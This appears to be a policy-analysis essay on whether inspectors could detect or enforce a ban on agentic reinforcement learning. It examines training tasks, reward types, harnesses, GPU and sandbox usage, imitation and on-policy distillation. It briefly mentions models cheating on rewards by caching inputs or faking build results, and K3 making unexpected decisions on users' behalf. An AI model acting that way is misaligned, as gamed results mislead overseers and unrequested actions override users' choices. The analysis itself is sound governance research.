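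Counting environments is also difficult in practice because developers define them differently. Zeng and colleagues count each task as its own environment, so their collection appears 62 times as broad as DeepSeek's, which has 1,827 environments. But DeepSeek puts more than two tasks in each environment on average, and neither count measures how much the environments differ. A developer near a legal limit could put hotels, flights and restaurants behind one set of functions and report a single environment.

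The breadth of the training tasks would be most useful for checking a narrow claim. If a company says it is building an assistant for radiologists and the inspector finds tasks about airline refunds, the company would need to explain them. Breadth would be much less useful for checking a company's claim that it is building a general assistant, because a broad task list fits that claim. Aguirre treats generality and autonomy as separate properties, and the range of environments is mainly evidence of generality.

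### Programs that check results and models that grade answers

The rewards might reveal more about the product than the tasks do. With an outcome reward, a program checks whether the attempt reached the right result. With a rubric reward, a model grades the attempt against written criteria, such as whether an explanation is clear and complete. An inspector might expect outcome rewards in agent training and rubric rewards in chatbot training, and DeepSeek's merged stage roughly followed that division.

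However, developers also use outcome rewards to train models on mathematics. A homework tutor that never operates another program still has to get the right answer, and the simplest way to train it is to compare its answers with known ones. Coding assistants need tests for the same reason. An inspector who treated outcome rewards as a sign of an agent would flag R1, even though it performed poorly as one.

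Developers also use rubrics to train agents. DeepSeek grades some of its search agent's work against rubrics to make its answers helpful as well as factually correct. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar combination, in which the model learns from tasks with checkable results and from grading its own output. Moonshot used self-grading to extend training to open-ended work. An agent needs this training to write a market report about as much as a chatbot needs it to write a wedding speech.

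The details of the rewards don't reveal much about the product either. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes rewards written on the assumption that the model will cheat. When K3 practices writing fast code for graphics processors, the scoring program penalizes tricks such as storing the inputs from an earlier run. A web development project gets zero if it fails to build or if the model fakes the result. These precautions suggest that Moonshot was training a capable programmer, but training a coding assistant that never acts without permission would require them too.

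### Many turns and recovery from mistakes

Long tasks seem closer to what makes a model an agent. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* gives some evidence about what a model gains from practicing them. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on multi-turn tasks, then put the original and trained models in the same situations and compared 16 possible next actions from each.

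| | Programming | FrozenLake, a simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better actions | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a deliberate mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks finished after a mistake, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks finished after a mistake, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations the trained model was no better than the original, and slightly worse on average. It was much better at recovering after something had gone wrong. But it needed time to recover, so when the researchers allowed only a few turns, its advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

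An agent that works unattended needs this skill because nobody is there to point out its mistakes. The finding comes from a small model and short tasks, but it is good reason to think that a developer who left out multi-turn practice would get a worse agent.

Research assistants also need the skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a research product that the company trained through end-to-end agentic reinforcement learning. The model tries many strategies for answering a question, earns a reward for a correct answer and learns from the whole trajectory. If a user asks whether a medicine interacts with grapefruit, the assistant needs to notice when its first search has found the wrong medicine and search again. That takes several turns, even though the end result is only a report of what the assistant found.

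A developer who wanted only a tool might still use fewer long tasks, because training on them can make a model too quick to act on its own. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*, lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. It explains that because training emphasized long, difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intention is unclear. This is a worse flaw in a tool than in an agent, because a tool is meant to leave decisions to the user. The *proportion* of long tasks may therefore be some evidence of which product a developer is building. But Moonshot sells K3 for chat despite the problem and suggests controlling it with firmer instructions, so commercial pressure hasn't forced it to train tools and agents separately.

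### Permission to change something

A task list can also show whether the model practices changing things or only looking them up. This feature comes closest to Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an action and executing it. DeepSeek's trip planner only reads a database, and a program scores the submitted itinerary. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model works for a bank, a shop or an airline, and its tools can change customers' records. After the conversation with a simulated customer, a program checks the final state of the database and what the model told the customer.

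In one banking task, a customer has locked a debit card by entering the wrong PIN and wants it unlocked. The bank's rules require the model to refuse, close the card and order a replacement. The model being trained wrongly promised that fast delivery and a premium design were free, so the method generated an easier task containing only the replacement order.

To build each new task, a model finds the relevant rules, writes the customer's records and a script for the simulated customer, and lists the correct actions. A program then runs those actions on a fresh copy of the database to check that they work, and another model compares the task with the full rules. Fine-tuning followed by this training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on the banking benchmark from 25.0 to 60.8 percent. The new tasks themselves accounted for a fairly small part of that gain, since the method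 beat ordinary GRPO by 5.0 points.

An inspector who saw a reward for closing accounts could reasonably conclude that the model was learning to act, but not that the company was building a banned agent. Aguirre would permit narrow agents that stay under control, and a system that can only replace bank cards might well qualify.

The bank could also deploy the model as a tool that prepares the order for a clerk to check and submit. To be useful, the model would still need to choose the right card, delivery option and fee, and the surest way to teach this is to let it make the changes in a practice database and check the result. Similarly, a coding assistant that only proposes repairs will propose better ones if it has practiced editing files and running tests in a sandbox.

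A lack of write access during training doesn't show that the product will be only a tool, either. A model that has learned to plan trips from read-only databases has practiced most of what it needs to book them. It would probably be less reliable at booking than a model trained with real consequences, such as a payment that fails halfway through, but how much less is an open question. Whether training connects to real outside systems is an even poorer sign, because Wang and colleagues' model learned to change bank records without access to any bank.

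### Practice in several harnesses

Some developers train a model in many different harnesses, which looks suspicious for a tool that will be used in one product. Moonshot trained K3 with interchangeable parts for tools, instructions, memory and subordinate agents. It could assemble these parts into its own Kimi Code or into copies of other companies' products, including Claude Code and Codex, and it used different combinations for different groups of tasks.

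*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a later version of the coding model mentioned earlier, explains the purpose of training in several harnesses. A model that practices in a single harness may learn to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. If the harness always tells the model when to review its work and when to stop, for example, the model may fail to plan for itself in a harness that doesn't. The developers therefore used mini-swe-agent, which gives a clean training signal, and several complete products.

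Training across harnesses is meant to make the model capable in all of them, with less help from the surrounding software. This would matter a great deal under a ban on models, because if the training works, a developer who restricts the official harness restricts the model less than it seems.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested multi-harness training on a small scale. They trained two versions of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 software tasks in four harnesses. The first version compared each attempt's reward only with others from the same harness, while the second compared rewards across all four. On SWE-bench Verified, the first gained an average of 0.48 percentage points in the four training harnesses, and the second gained 0.77. In a fifth harness not used in training, the changes were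 -0.03 and +0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The choice of harness made a much larger difference. Averaged over the models in the study, success ranged from 2.14 percent in the worst of the four harnesses to 9.27 percent in the best, a gap of 7.13 points. This supports inspecting the harness, at least for a model this weak. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far stronger model, solved between 72 and 74 percent of the same benchmark in several harnesses. The study doesn't show that varied practice is useless, because both versions trained in all four harnesses and there was no single-harness version to compare them with. Both also learned mostly from old recordings of a small model that rarely succeeded.

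A tool can need varied practice because its developer sells it to other companies. A publisher might put the model in an editing program, a hospital in a records system and a school in a tutoring site, each with its own instructions and search functions. All three could leave every decision to a person and would still want a model that doesn't depend on the conventions of one harness. K3 still depends on its harness to some extent, despite its training. Moonshot warns that K3's output quality may become highly unstable if a harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

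## Do computing load and sandboxes differ between the two kinds of training?

A company can relabel its training tasks but can't easily hide its equipment. Reinforcement learning runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI training. Agent training often also uses thousands of sandboxes to run the model's commands. If training agents required different equipment from training tools, or used the same equipment differently, an inspector could learn something about which kind of training was happening without reading the tasks.

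### Writing attempts and updating weights

In pre-training, GPUs repeat much the same calculation for weeks, reading batches of text and adjusting the model's weights. Reinforcement learning has two main jobs, generating the model's attempts at tasks and updating the weights. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that can arrange these jobs in two ways. The same GPUs can alternate between the jobs, or separate groups of GPUs can each do one job at the same time, with the updates based on attempts by a slightly older copy of the model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the second arrangement was 1.76 times as fast as the first.

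The two-job pattern can show that a company is doing reinforcement learning. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent during pre-training, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. But the same pattern also appears when companies train reasoning models. LMSYS (2026) reports a 12-hour run in which the same GPUs generated attempts and updated Kimi K3, raising its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 43.3 to 76.7 percent.

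Wide variation in how long attempts take is another possible sign of agent training. If the GPUs alternate between generating attempts and updating the model, each update has to wait for the slowest attempt, and an agent working on a large project can take far longer than one that gives up early. K3's attempts could run to a million tokens. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot paused the unfinished attempts once a set fraction had finished, then resumed them in the next round. By sharing GPUs and saving memory, Moonshot kept an experiment at this length within a few hundred GPUs.

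But reasoning attempts also vary in length, since a hard competition problem can take dozens of times as many tokens as a grade-school one. Zhang, Ning and colleagues note that a batch with a 30-second video clip may take ten times as long as one with only text. Their software handles single answers, video and agent tasks, so finding it on a company's computers would not show whether the company was training a tool or an agent.

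The amount of calculation doesn't separate the two kinds of training either. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides it into three parts:

$$
F_{\text{total}}=F_{\text{rollout}}+F_{\text{update}}+F_{\text{reward}}.
$$

$F_{\text{rollout}}$ is the computation used to write attempts, $F_{\text{update}}$ is the computation used to adjust the weights, and $F_{\text{reward}}$ is the computation used by any model that scores the attempts. The first two depend mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens. A thousand mathematics solutions of 20,000 tokens and 200 software repairs of 100,000 tokens both come to 20 million tokens, so by this estimate they need about the same computation. In practice the repairs would need somewhat more, because the model has to take more earlier text into account at each step. A company could produce the same increase with very long mathematics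 solutions.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the actual costs of one large training run on several kinds of task, including coding-agent tasks. Reinforcement learning for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, cost $2.6 million. Generating the model's attempts at the tasks took 43.8 percent of this, updating the weights 43.5 percent and grading the attempts 12.7 percent. This breakdown doesn't separate the agent tasks from the others.

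### What the sandboxes do

Sandboxes look more promising, because a model that only writes answers doesn't need a computer to work on. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Amazon, describes a service that created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks of October 2026. Most of the runs used only 16 GPUs, eight to write attempts and eight to update a 35-billion-parameter model.

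Each attempt normally uses two sandboxes. In the first, the model works on a reported bug. When it stops, the training software copies the model's changes into a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests. The test result becomes the reward for GRPO, and the software deletes both sandboxes.

The average run created about 26,000 sandboxes, often in bursts. One run started 64 attempts within a second. When two runs started together, they requested 132 sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second across that group of runs.

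A running sandbox is idle most of the time. In a sample of the runs, sandboxes that held a working agent spent 74 to 91 percent of their lifetimes waiting for the model to write its next action. In another sample, which covered more of the service's users, sandboxes used an average of 10.5 percent of the processor capacity reserved for them. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost between 1.7 and 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs.

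The GPUs that updated the weights also waited for 65 to 78 percent of each training step in three of the four groups of runs. But starting sandboxes for the agents took at most 0.9 percent of the step time that Yan and colleagues traced. Running one set of tests per attempt took 8 to 11 percent. Most of the remaining wait was probably for the model to finish writing, which happens in reasoning training too.

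K3's sandboxes spent even more of their time waiting. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, citing Moonshot's technical report, says that text generation could take up about 98 percent of a sandbox's life and that the company created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training and evaluation. That total overstates how many the training needed, because it includes sandboxes for testing the model. AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* also gives the 98 percent figure. Moonshot's own abstract, *Kimi K3*, confirms that the company trained agents on attempts of up to a million tokens, with sandboxes that kept their state.

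Moonshot paused sandboxes during waits so that they used no processor time or memory. Saving a sandbox took 133 milliseconds and resuming it took 49. An inspector who measured only processor load would see little sign of the waiting, but the sandbox software's records would still show a long series of pauses.

Moonshot also needed unusually strong isolation. Its agents had caused crashes and deadlocks in ordinary containers, which share the core of the host's operating system. The company switched to small virtual machines in which an agent could mount disks or run containers. This is decent evidence that the model was doing a wide range of computer work, but a coding assistant that helps engineers with such work would benefit from the same training.

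### Kimi-Dev's fleet for single answers

Kimi-Dev shows why the number of sandboxes is a poor test of whether a developer is training a tool or an agent. Its reinforcement learning was single-turn, but scoring each code change still required running tests. Yang and colleagues built infrastructure that could support more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, and they describe it as suited to both competitive programming and software engineering.

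They needed that capacity because they trained on many attempts at a time. The model made 10 attempts at each of 1,024 problems, which gave 10,240 code changes to check. Running all the tests at once would take about as many sandboxes as the infrastructure could hold.

Amazon's agent training reached a similar peak of 11,858 sandboxes at once, though each had only a tenth of a processor core. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes infrastructure for tens of thousands of sandboxes. An inspector who set a limit of 10,000 would flag all three companies, including the one training its model as a tool.

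The inspector could do better by checking when the sandboxes run. In Kimi-Dev's training, the tests could start only after the model had finished writing. In Amazon's, a sandbox opened at the start of an attempt and received commands throughout. A log of those commands would let the inspector quickly tell single-turn training from practice with tools.

This is probably the clearest physical difference between the two methods, but the training of many permitted products, such as o3 in ChatGPT, resembles agent training in this respect. Mathematics training can also use sandboxes and produce bursts that the inspector would see. Before building Sandman, the Amazon team ran sandboxes on a hosted service. When Python and mathematics attempts finished together, requests to close their sessions reached about 117 per second, including retries, and attempts timed out.

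### Agents trained without a fleet

Developers can also train an agent without giving it working tools. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations involving more than 5,000 tools. When the model called a tool, the training software returned a recorded response if it had one. Otherwise, a second language model made up a plausible one.

A language model also scored each attempt, checking it against a list of yes-or-no conditions for each of the user's requests. One such condition was whether the model being trained had offered a cheaper van after finding that a loan payment was over budget. After training on about 8,000 examples, the model scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench than it had after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 10 and 12 points higher on two other tests of tool use.

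Training an agent on simulated tool responses would use equipment much like that for training a chatbot. GPUs would run the model being trained, along with models that supplied the tool responses and grades. Chatbot training often uses a model as a grader too. An inspector looking for sandboxes would find none, even though the model was practicing multi-turn tool use throughout.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used real but very simple tools in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. Their agents planned trips with six functions that looked up information such as flights, restaurants and distances in a local database. The model could make up to 60 tool calls per attempt, although the successful examples used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2. The largest model had 7 billion parameters and trained on two machines with eight GPUs each.

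That model was trained on 1,000 requests in five passes, with eight attempts at each request per pass, or 40,000 attempts in all. This took 368 GPU-hours, or 23 hours on 16 GPUs. It raised the model's success rate on new requests to 62.8 percent, from 19.7 percent after fine-tuning. The much larger Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 11.8 percent. The GPU-hours probably leave out the computing used by a large DeepSeek model, which converted each itinerary into a standard format for scoring.

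| Training | Tool use during an attempt | Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Many turns | 51.2 million, including evaluation |
| Amazon's coding agents | Many turns | About 26,000 per run |
| Kimi-Dev's code editing | None | Capacity for over 10,000 at once |
| CM2's tool-using agent | Many turns, with simulated or recorded responses | None for tools |
| Wu and colleagues' travel planner | Up to 60 calls | None, only a local database |

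The two small agents are weaker evidence about the systems that a tools-only rule would ban. Both were limited to calling functions, and neither had to install software or repair a large project. With the reward that worked best for planning trips, the travel planner's average accuracy on general knowledge questions that required search fell from 41.9 to 36.7 percent. A developer would have to do much more to produce a general agent like K3.

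A frontier company that used no sandboxes would probably have trouble training a strong coding agent by reinforcement learning, so an inspector could take their absence as some evidence that the company had not trained one. It would be weaker evidence about agents that handle bookings or customer accounts, since databases and simulated tools can provide much of their practice.

### Reinforcement learning's share of the computing

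An inspector might also ask how much of a company's total computing goes into reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a computing budget for post-training (everything after pre-training) of more than 10 percent of the pre-training budget, or at least 9 percent of the two combined. That figure includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning's share of computing may be rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent of the total for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. That 28 percent equals 39 percent of the computing used for pre-training, far above DeepSeek's minimum. However, DeepSeek-V3.2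 is about a thousand times as large as the 680-million-parameter model, and the trend may not continue that far.

At least one coding model, Cursor's Composer 1.5, may have used more computing for reinforcement learning than for pre-training its base model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed this. The account is secondhand, but it fits the way Cursor later trained Composer 2.

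A high share is not a reliable sign of an agent, despite the example of Composer 1.5. DeepSeek's experimental V3.2-Speciale is a counterexample. DeepSeek calls it a "high-compute variant" and trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning data only, with a smaller penalty for long answers. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A company that wanted a better mathematics tool would have good reason to use as much computing power.

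Reinforcement learning's share of a developer's training compute is also easy to misread because it depends on who did the pre-training. Suppose pre-training a base model takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes another 20. If the same company does both, reinforcement learning is 17 percent of its total. If the developer instead downloads an open-weight base model, reinforcement learning is 100 percent of its own training compute. The model and its abilities would be the same in either case.

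A low share doesn't rule out agent training either. The travel planner's training took 368 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek's report assumes for a faster GPU, that would cost $736, about 0.03 percent of what MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning cost.

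## Can agent skills be taught without reinforcement learning in the final model?

A ban on agentic RL would cover much of the training described so far. But a model can also learn to act as an agent by predicting records of agents' work, by imitating finished trajectories, or by having a stronger model score its attempts token by token. A developer who used only these methods to train the final model could show an inspector a training run with no rewards for completing tasks.

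### Predicting the next step of an agent's work

Mid-training, like pre-training, trains a model to predict text. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes how to train agents this way by choosing the right text. The researchers started from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Kimi-Dev was built on and a 32-billion-parameter version of it.

Most of their text came from about 10 million pull requests, which are code changes that programmers propose to a project on GitHub. The researchers rewrote each one in a few steps:

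1. They collected the accepted pull request, the bug report behind it (if there was one) and the individual code changes in order.
2. They worked backward from the final change to find out which files the programmer had altered, and inserted the full text of those files as they had been before.
3. A Qwen3 model summarized the pull request and expanded terse notes such as "fix" into proper explanations.
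4. They arranged everything in the order in which an agent would come across it, with the problem first, then the files, then the edits with their explanations.

Before the model predicts an edit, it reads the problem and the relevant code, as an agent would. These records came to 68.6 billion tokens. But they leave out much of what agents do. They include only the files that needed changing, so the model never sees an unsuccessful search, and they don't show a test failing after an edit.

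For that, the researchers ran another model, GLM-4.6, as an agent on real software tasks, up to four times per task, in containers where it could run the tests. This produced about 18,500 successful runs and 55,500 failures. They kept the failures because those runs still show an agent reading an error message and trying something else. They used the successful runs three times, which brought the total to about 4.5 billion tokens (3 × 0.7 billion from successes plus 2.4 billion from failures).

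The table gives the share of bugs in SWE-bench Verified that each version of the 72-billion-parameter model solved as an agent. None of the versions was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Mid-training | Fine-tuning afterward | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs only | None | 47.1% |
| Agent runs and Python pull requests | None | 54.8% |
| None | 18,500 successful runs | 56.6% |
| All pull requests | 18,500 successful runs | 58.2% |
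| All pull requests and agent runs | 18,500 successful runs | 58.5% |

The second row is the most important for an inspector. Text prediction alone produced an agent that solved 54.8 percent of the bugs, while Kimi-Dev's agent solved 48.6 percent after single-turn RL and fine-tuning on about 5,000 trajectories. The comparison slightly favors daVinci-Dev, because its researchers repaired a few faulty test cases in the benchmark. They report that the model could work as an agent straight after mid-training only when the mix included the agent runs.

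The last three rows show less benefit from mid-training. Given 18,500 good examples to imitate, the original Qwen model reached 56.6 percent without any mid-training, and mid-training on the full 73.1 billion tokens added only 1.9 points. The researchers also fine-tuned the finished Kimi-Dev on the same examples, and it scored 56.2 percent. So Kimi-Dev's advantage, which was large when examples were scarce, had disappeared.

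An inspector watching daVinci-Dev's mid-training would see GPUs processing text, and would not see the model attempting tasks, receiving scores or using sandboxes. The inspector could recognize the agent runs in the data, since they consist of commands and the computer's responses, but they made up only 6 percent of the tokens. A developer of tools might also want agent runs in its training data. The 72-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems answered in a single response, rose from 64.3 to 76.7 percent after mid-training on the Python pull requests and the agent runs. *daVinci-Dev* also reports gains on science questions, although for this model they were under two points.

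Kuaishou used a comparable stage for its coding agent. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* describes mid-training on about 20 billion tokens of bug reports, pull requests and code changes from GitHub, together with worked reasoning and instructions whose results a program could check. Kuaishou also added simulated sessions in which a model makes a plan, acts and observes the result. This stage came before any training on real agent sessions and was meant to raise the limit on what later training could achieve. KAT-Coder then went through supervised fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning, and it solved 73.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell from its score how much the mid-training contributed.

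### How many examples does imitation need?

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the smallest training set in the literature, 78 records of software and research projects. Four doctoral students produced the records by working with GPT-5, repeating each project until it succeeded. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on these records. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research projects, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score to only 47.8 percent.

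Xiao and colleagues conclude that autonomy comes from careful selection of examples and not from their number. Several details make the result narrower than that:

- GLM-4.5 was already a capable agent. The experiment shows that 78 examples can improve an agent, not that they can turn a chatbot into one.
- AgencyBench has only ten tasks, which come from the same two fields as the training projects. The paper illustrates its user requests with a project to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is also to build a Gomoku game.
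- The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On the other seven scores the paper reports, which cover customer service, programming and scientific computing, the average rose from 42.1 to 45.6 percent. The paper's own average of 57.2 percent includes AgencyBench, and it is higher than the individual scores support.
- The 10,000 examples came from a different source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer. The difference was 25.7 percentage points, not the 53.7 points that one passage gives. The larger figure is a relative improvement.

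Later work with weaker models suggests the opposite. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 agent trajectories. Each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting unseen trajectories by 6.5 to 12.7 percent. Choosing the best trajectories instead of random ones made a difference of 0.7 percent with 500 examples, which could have been chance, and 3.6 percent with 2,000. The study measured prediction error, not finished tasks, but for a small model at this scale the number of examples clearly mattered more than their selection.

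*OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) gives a more realistic idea of what imitation can do. The researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,447 successful runs in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired chip designs and the software around them. On 417 tasks from projects the model had not trained on, its success rate rose from 40.8 to 66.8 percent. Agentic RL then raised it to 74.2 percent. Imitation therefore accounted for 26.0 of the 33.4 points gained, but this model, too, was already a moderately skilled agent before the fine-tuning.

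The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the starting model. A strong agent may need fewer than a hundred to get better at a particular kind of project. daVinci-Dev's experiments suggest that a model that has only been through pre-training needs thousands. The original 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 38.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified after training on a small public set of runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 56.6 percent after training on the 18,500 runs by GLM-4.6.

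Agent examples alone may not be enough to teach agent skills. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web research, describes a collection that included 20,217 research trajectories. Fine-tuning only on agent data made the model worse at interacting with its tools, so the developers added general data. A run that teaches agent skills by imitation may therefore contain many ordinary questions and answers, which would make it look more like chatbot training.

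### On-policy distillation, one token at a time

In imitation, the student model learns from situations that the teacher got into, and a capable teacher seldom makes a beginner's mistakes. When the student makes one, it is in a situation it never saw in training, so its next choice is likely to be worse. This problem matters more in long tasks. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the teacher score the student's own attempts.

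The training code asks the teacher how probable it would have found each token that the student wrote. If $y_t$ is the token and $h_t$ is everything before it, the signal for that token is

$$
A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)},
$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. A positive value makes the token more probable in future, and a negative value makes it less probable.

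Suppose a student agent has just edited a file and can either stop or run the tests. It gives a probability of 0.40 to the token that ends its work and 0.60 to the token that starts the tests. The teacher, which has learned to check its repairs, gives these tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. If the student stops, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.40, or -2.08, so the training makes stopping less likely. If the student runs the tests, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.60, or +0.46.

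The average, weighted by how often the student makes each choice, is 0.40 × (-2.08) + 0.60 × 0.46, or about -0.56. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and negative otherwise. Its size is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student is from the teacher. Raising the average toward zero therefore makes the student behave more like the teacher. In this example the student learns to test its work, although it receives no signal about whether the repair was correct.

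A developer who already has reinforcement learning software needs to change very little. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that the log-ratio replaces the advantage. In some training code this is a one-line change. For agents, *IQuest-Q1* describes applying the signal to every token the student writes, including tool calls, but not to tool results, and limiting the signal's size.

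An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows how this differs from rewarding a result. A small model tried to answer a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing arithmetic, and never considered that the ice would melt. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the incorrect final answer, because it followed predictably from what the model had already written.

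Scoring every token also saves a great deal of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, which trained a small model on mathematics using both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. The model scored 67.6 percent on the 2024 AIME competition after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4 percent after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation. The comparison excludes the computing used to train the teacher.

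On-policy distillation has limits. According to *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026), the student should already perform adequately, because the teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training, so a higher score alone doesn't make a model a useful teacher. Developers therefore tend to use the method after some mid-training or imitation.

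### DeepSeek replaces its mixed stage

DeepSeek-V3.2's training ended with a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" that stage in the next generation. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. A single student model then attempted tasks from all these fields and learned from whichever specialists suited each task.

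DeepSeek had adopted the mixed stage partly to prevent catastrophic forgetting, but its account of V4 lists mixed reinforcement learning among the techniques that often make performance worse. DeepSeek also changed the distillation signal to compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. In the example above, this gives the average, -0.56, directly. Otherwise, the student's update would depend on whether it happened to stop (-2.08) or test (+0.46), and such chance differences can make training unstable.

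Other developers have made similar changes. Moonshot merged K3's nine teachers by on-policy distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe the method as increasingly common for reasoning and agent models, citing reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. DeepSeek kept the method for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a last stage with more than 40 teachers, some of which came from earlier points in the model's development or had a different architecture from the student.

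Whether a ban on agentic RL would cover these final stages depends on its wording. The student still makes attempts with many turns and tool calls, so the sandboxes still run, and something still scores the attempts. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* calls the log-ratio a reward. A ban on training a model on its own tool-using attempts would cover these stages, whatever the source of the scores, but a ban on rewarding a model for completing tasks would not. Developers can easily switch between the task reward and the teacher's signal. LMSYS describes training software that can either set the task reward to zero and use only the teacher's signal, or combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Neither wording would cover mid-training or imitation, in which the model makes no attempts.

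### Tracing the agent behind the agent

A defender of the ban can reply that somebody used agentic RL earlier. DeepSeek-V4's student learned without task rewards, but its teachers were trained with them. LIMI's examples came from GPT-5, and daVinci-Dev's agent runs came from GLM-4.6. If an inspector could trace every dataset and teacher to its origin, the ban could apply to the whole family of models instead of only the last training run.

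This works well against a company that trains its own teachers. If an inspector asked DeepSeek where the teachers came from, its records would show GRPO runs on agent tasks. The company couldn't avoid the ban by moving its reinforcement learning from the final model to the teachers. The inspector would have to go back quite far, since some of V4.1-Flash's 40 teachers came from earlier stages, but the records should exist.

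Tracing also works in principle when someone else owns the teacher model. *OffSeeker* (2026), which argues that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need" for research agents, describes fine-tuning on 33,000 trajectories that proprietary models produced while searching the live internet. An inspector couldn't see how the owners had trained those models, but would only need to know that they were agents and that the developer had copied their behavior.

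Pull requests are the main exception. Most of daVinci-Dev's data records the work of human programmers, so there is no earlier agent to find, apart from a model that wrote summaries. This exception is fairly small, because pull requests alone did not teach daVinci-Dev to work as an agent. It still needed the runs by GLM-4.6, either in mid-training or afterward.

### When anyone can download the teacher

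The reply is much weaker when the teacher's weights are public. Cui and colleagues, three researchers at Peking University, downloaded DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and ran it on their own tasks. They reached the 66.8 percent score without doing any agentic RL themselves. An inspector could trace the examples to DeepSeek and find plenty of agentic RL there, but DeepSeek had finished it before the project began. Banning new training, including that of DeepSeek's next model, wouldn't take the current model away from anyone who has a copy.

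The available teachers are also strong. On DeepSWE v1.1, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 percent of the tasks, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. V4.1-Flash is weaker at tasks that require scientific expertise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difficult set of command-line tasks, it scored 31.2 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. A developer can readily calculate these from public weights but may be unable to get them from a company that only sells access to its model.

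When trajectories are public, a developer doesn't even need to run a teacher. Cui and colleagues released their 8,447 examples, and the small set that daVinci-Dev used for comparison was also public. A developer can fine-tune a model on such text files without any contact with the agent that wrote them. Routine cleaning can make the files' origin harder to recognize. *ZGCM-1*, for instance, converted tool calls from several sources into a single format so that the model would learn one set of conventions.

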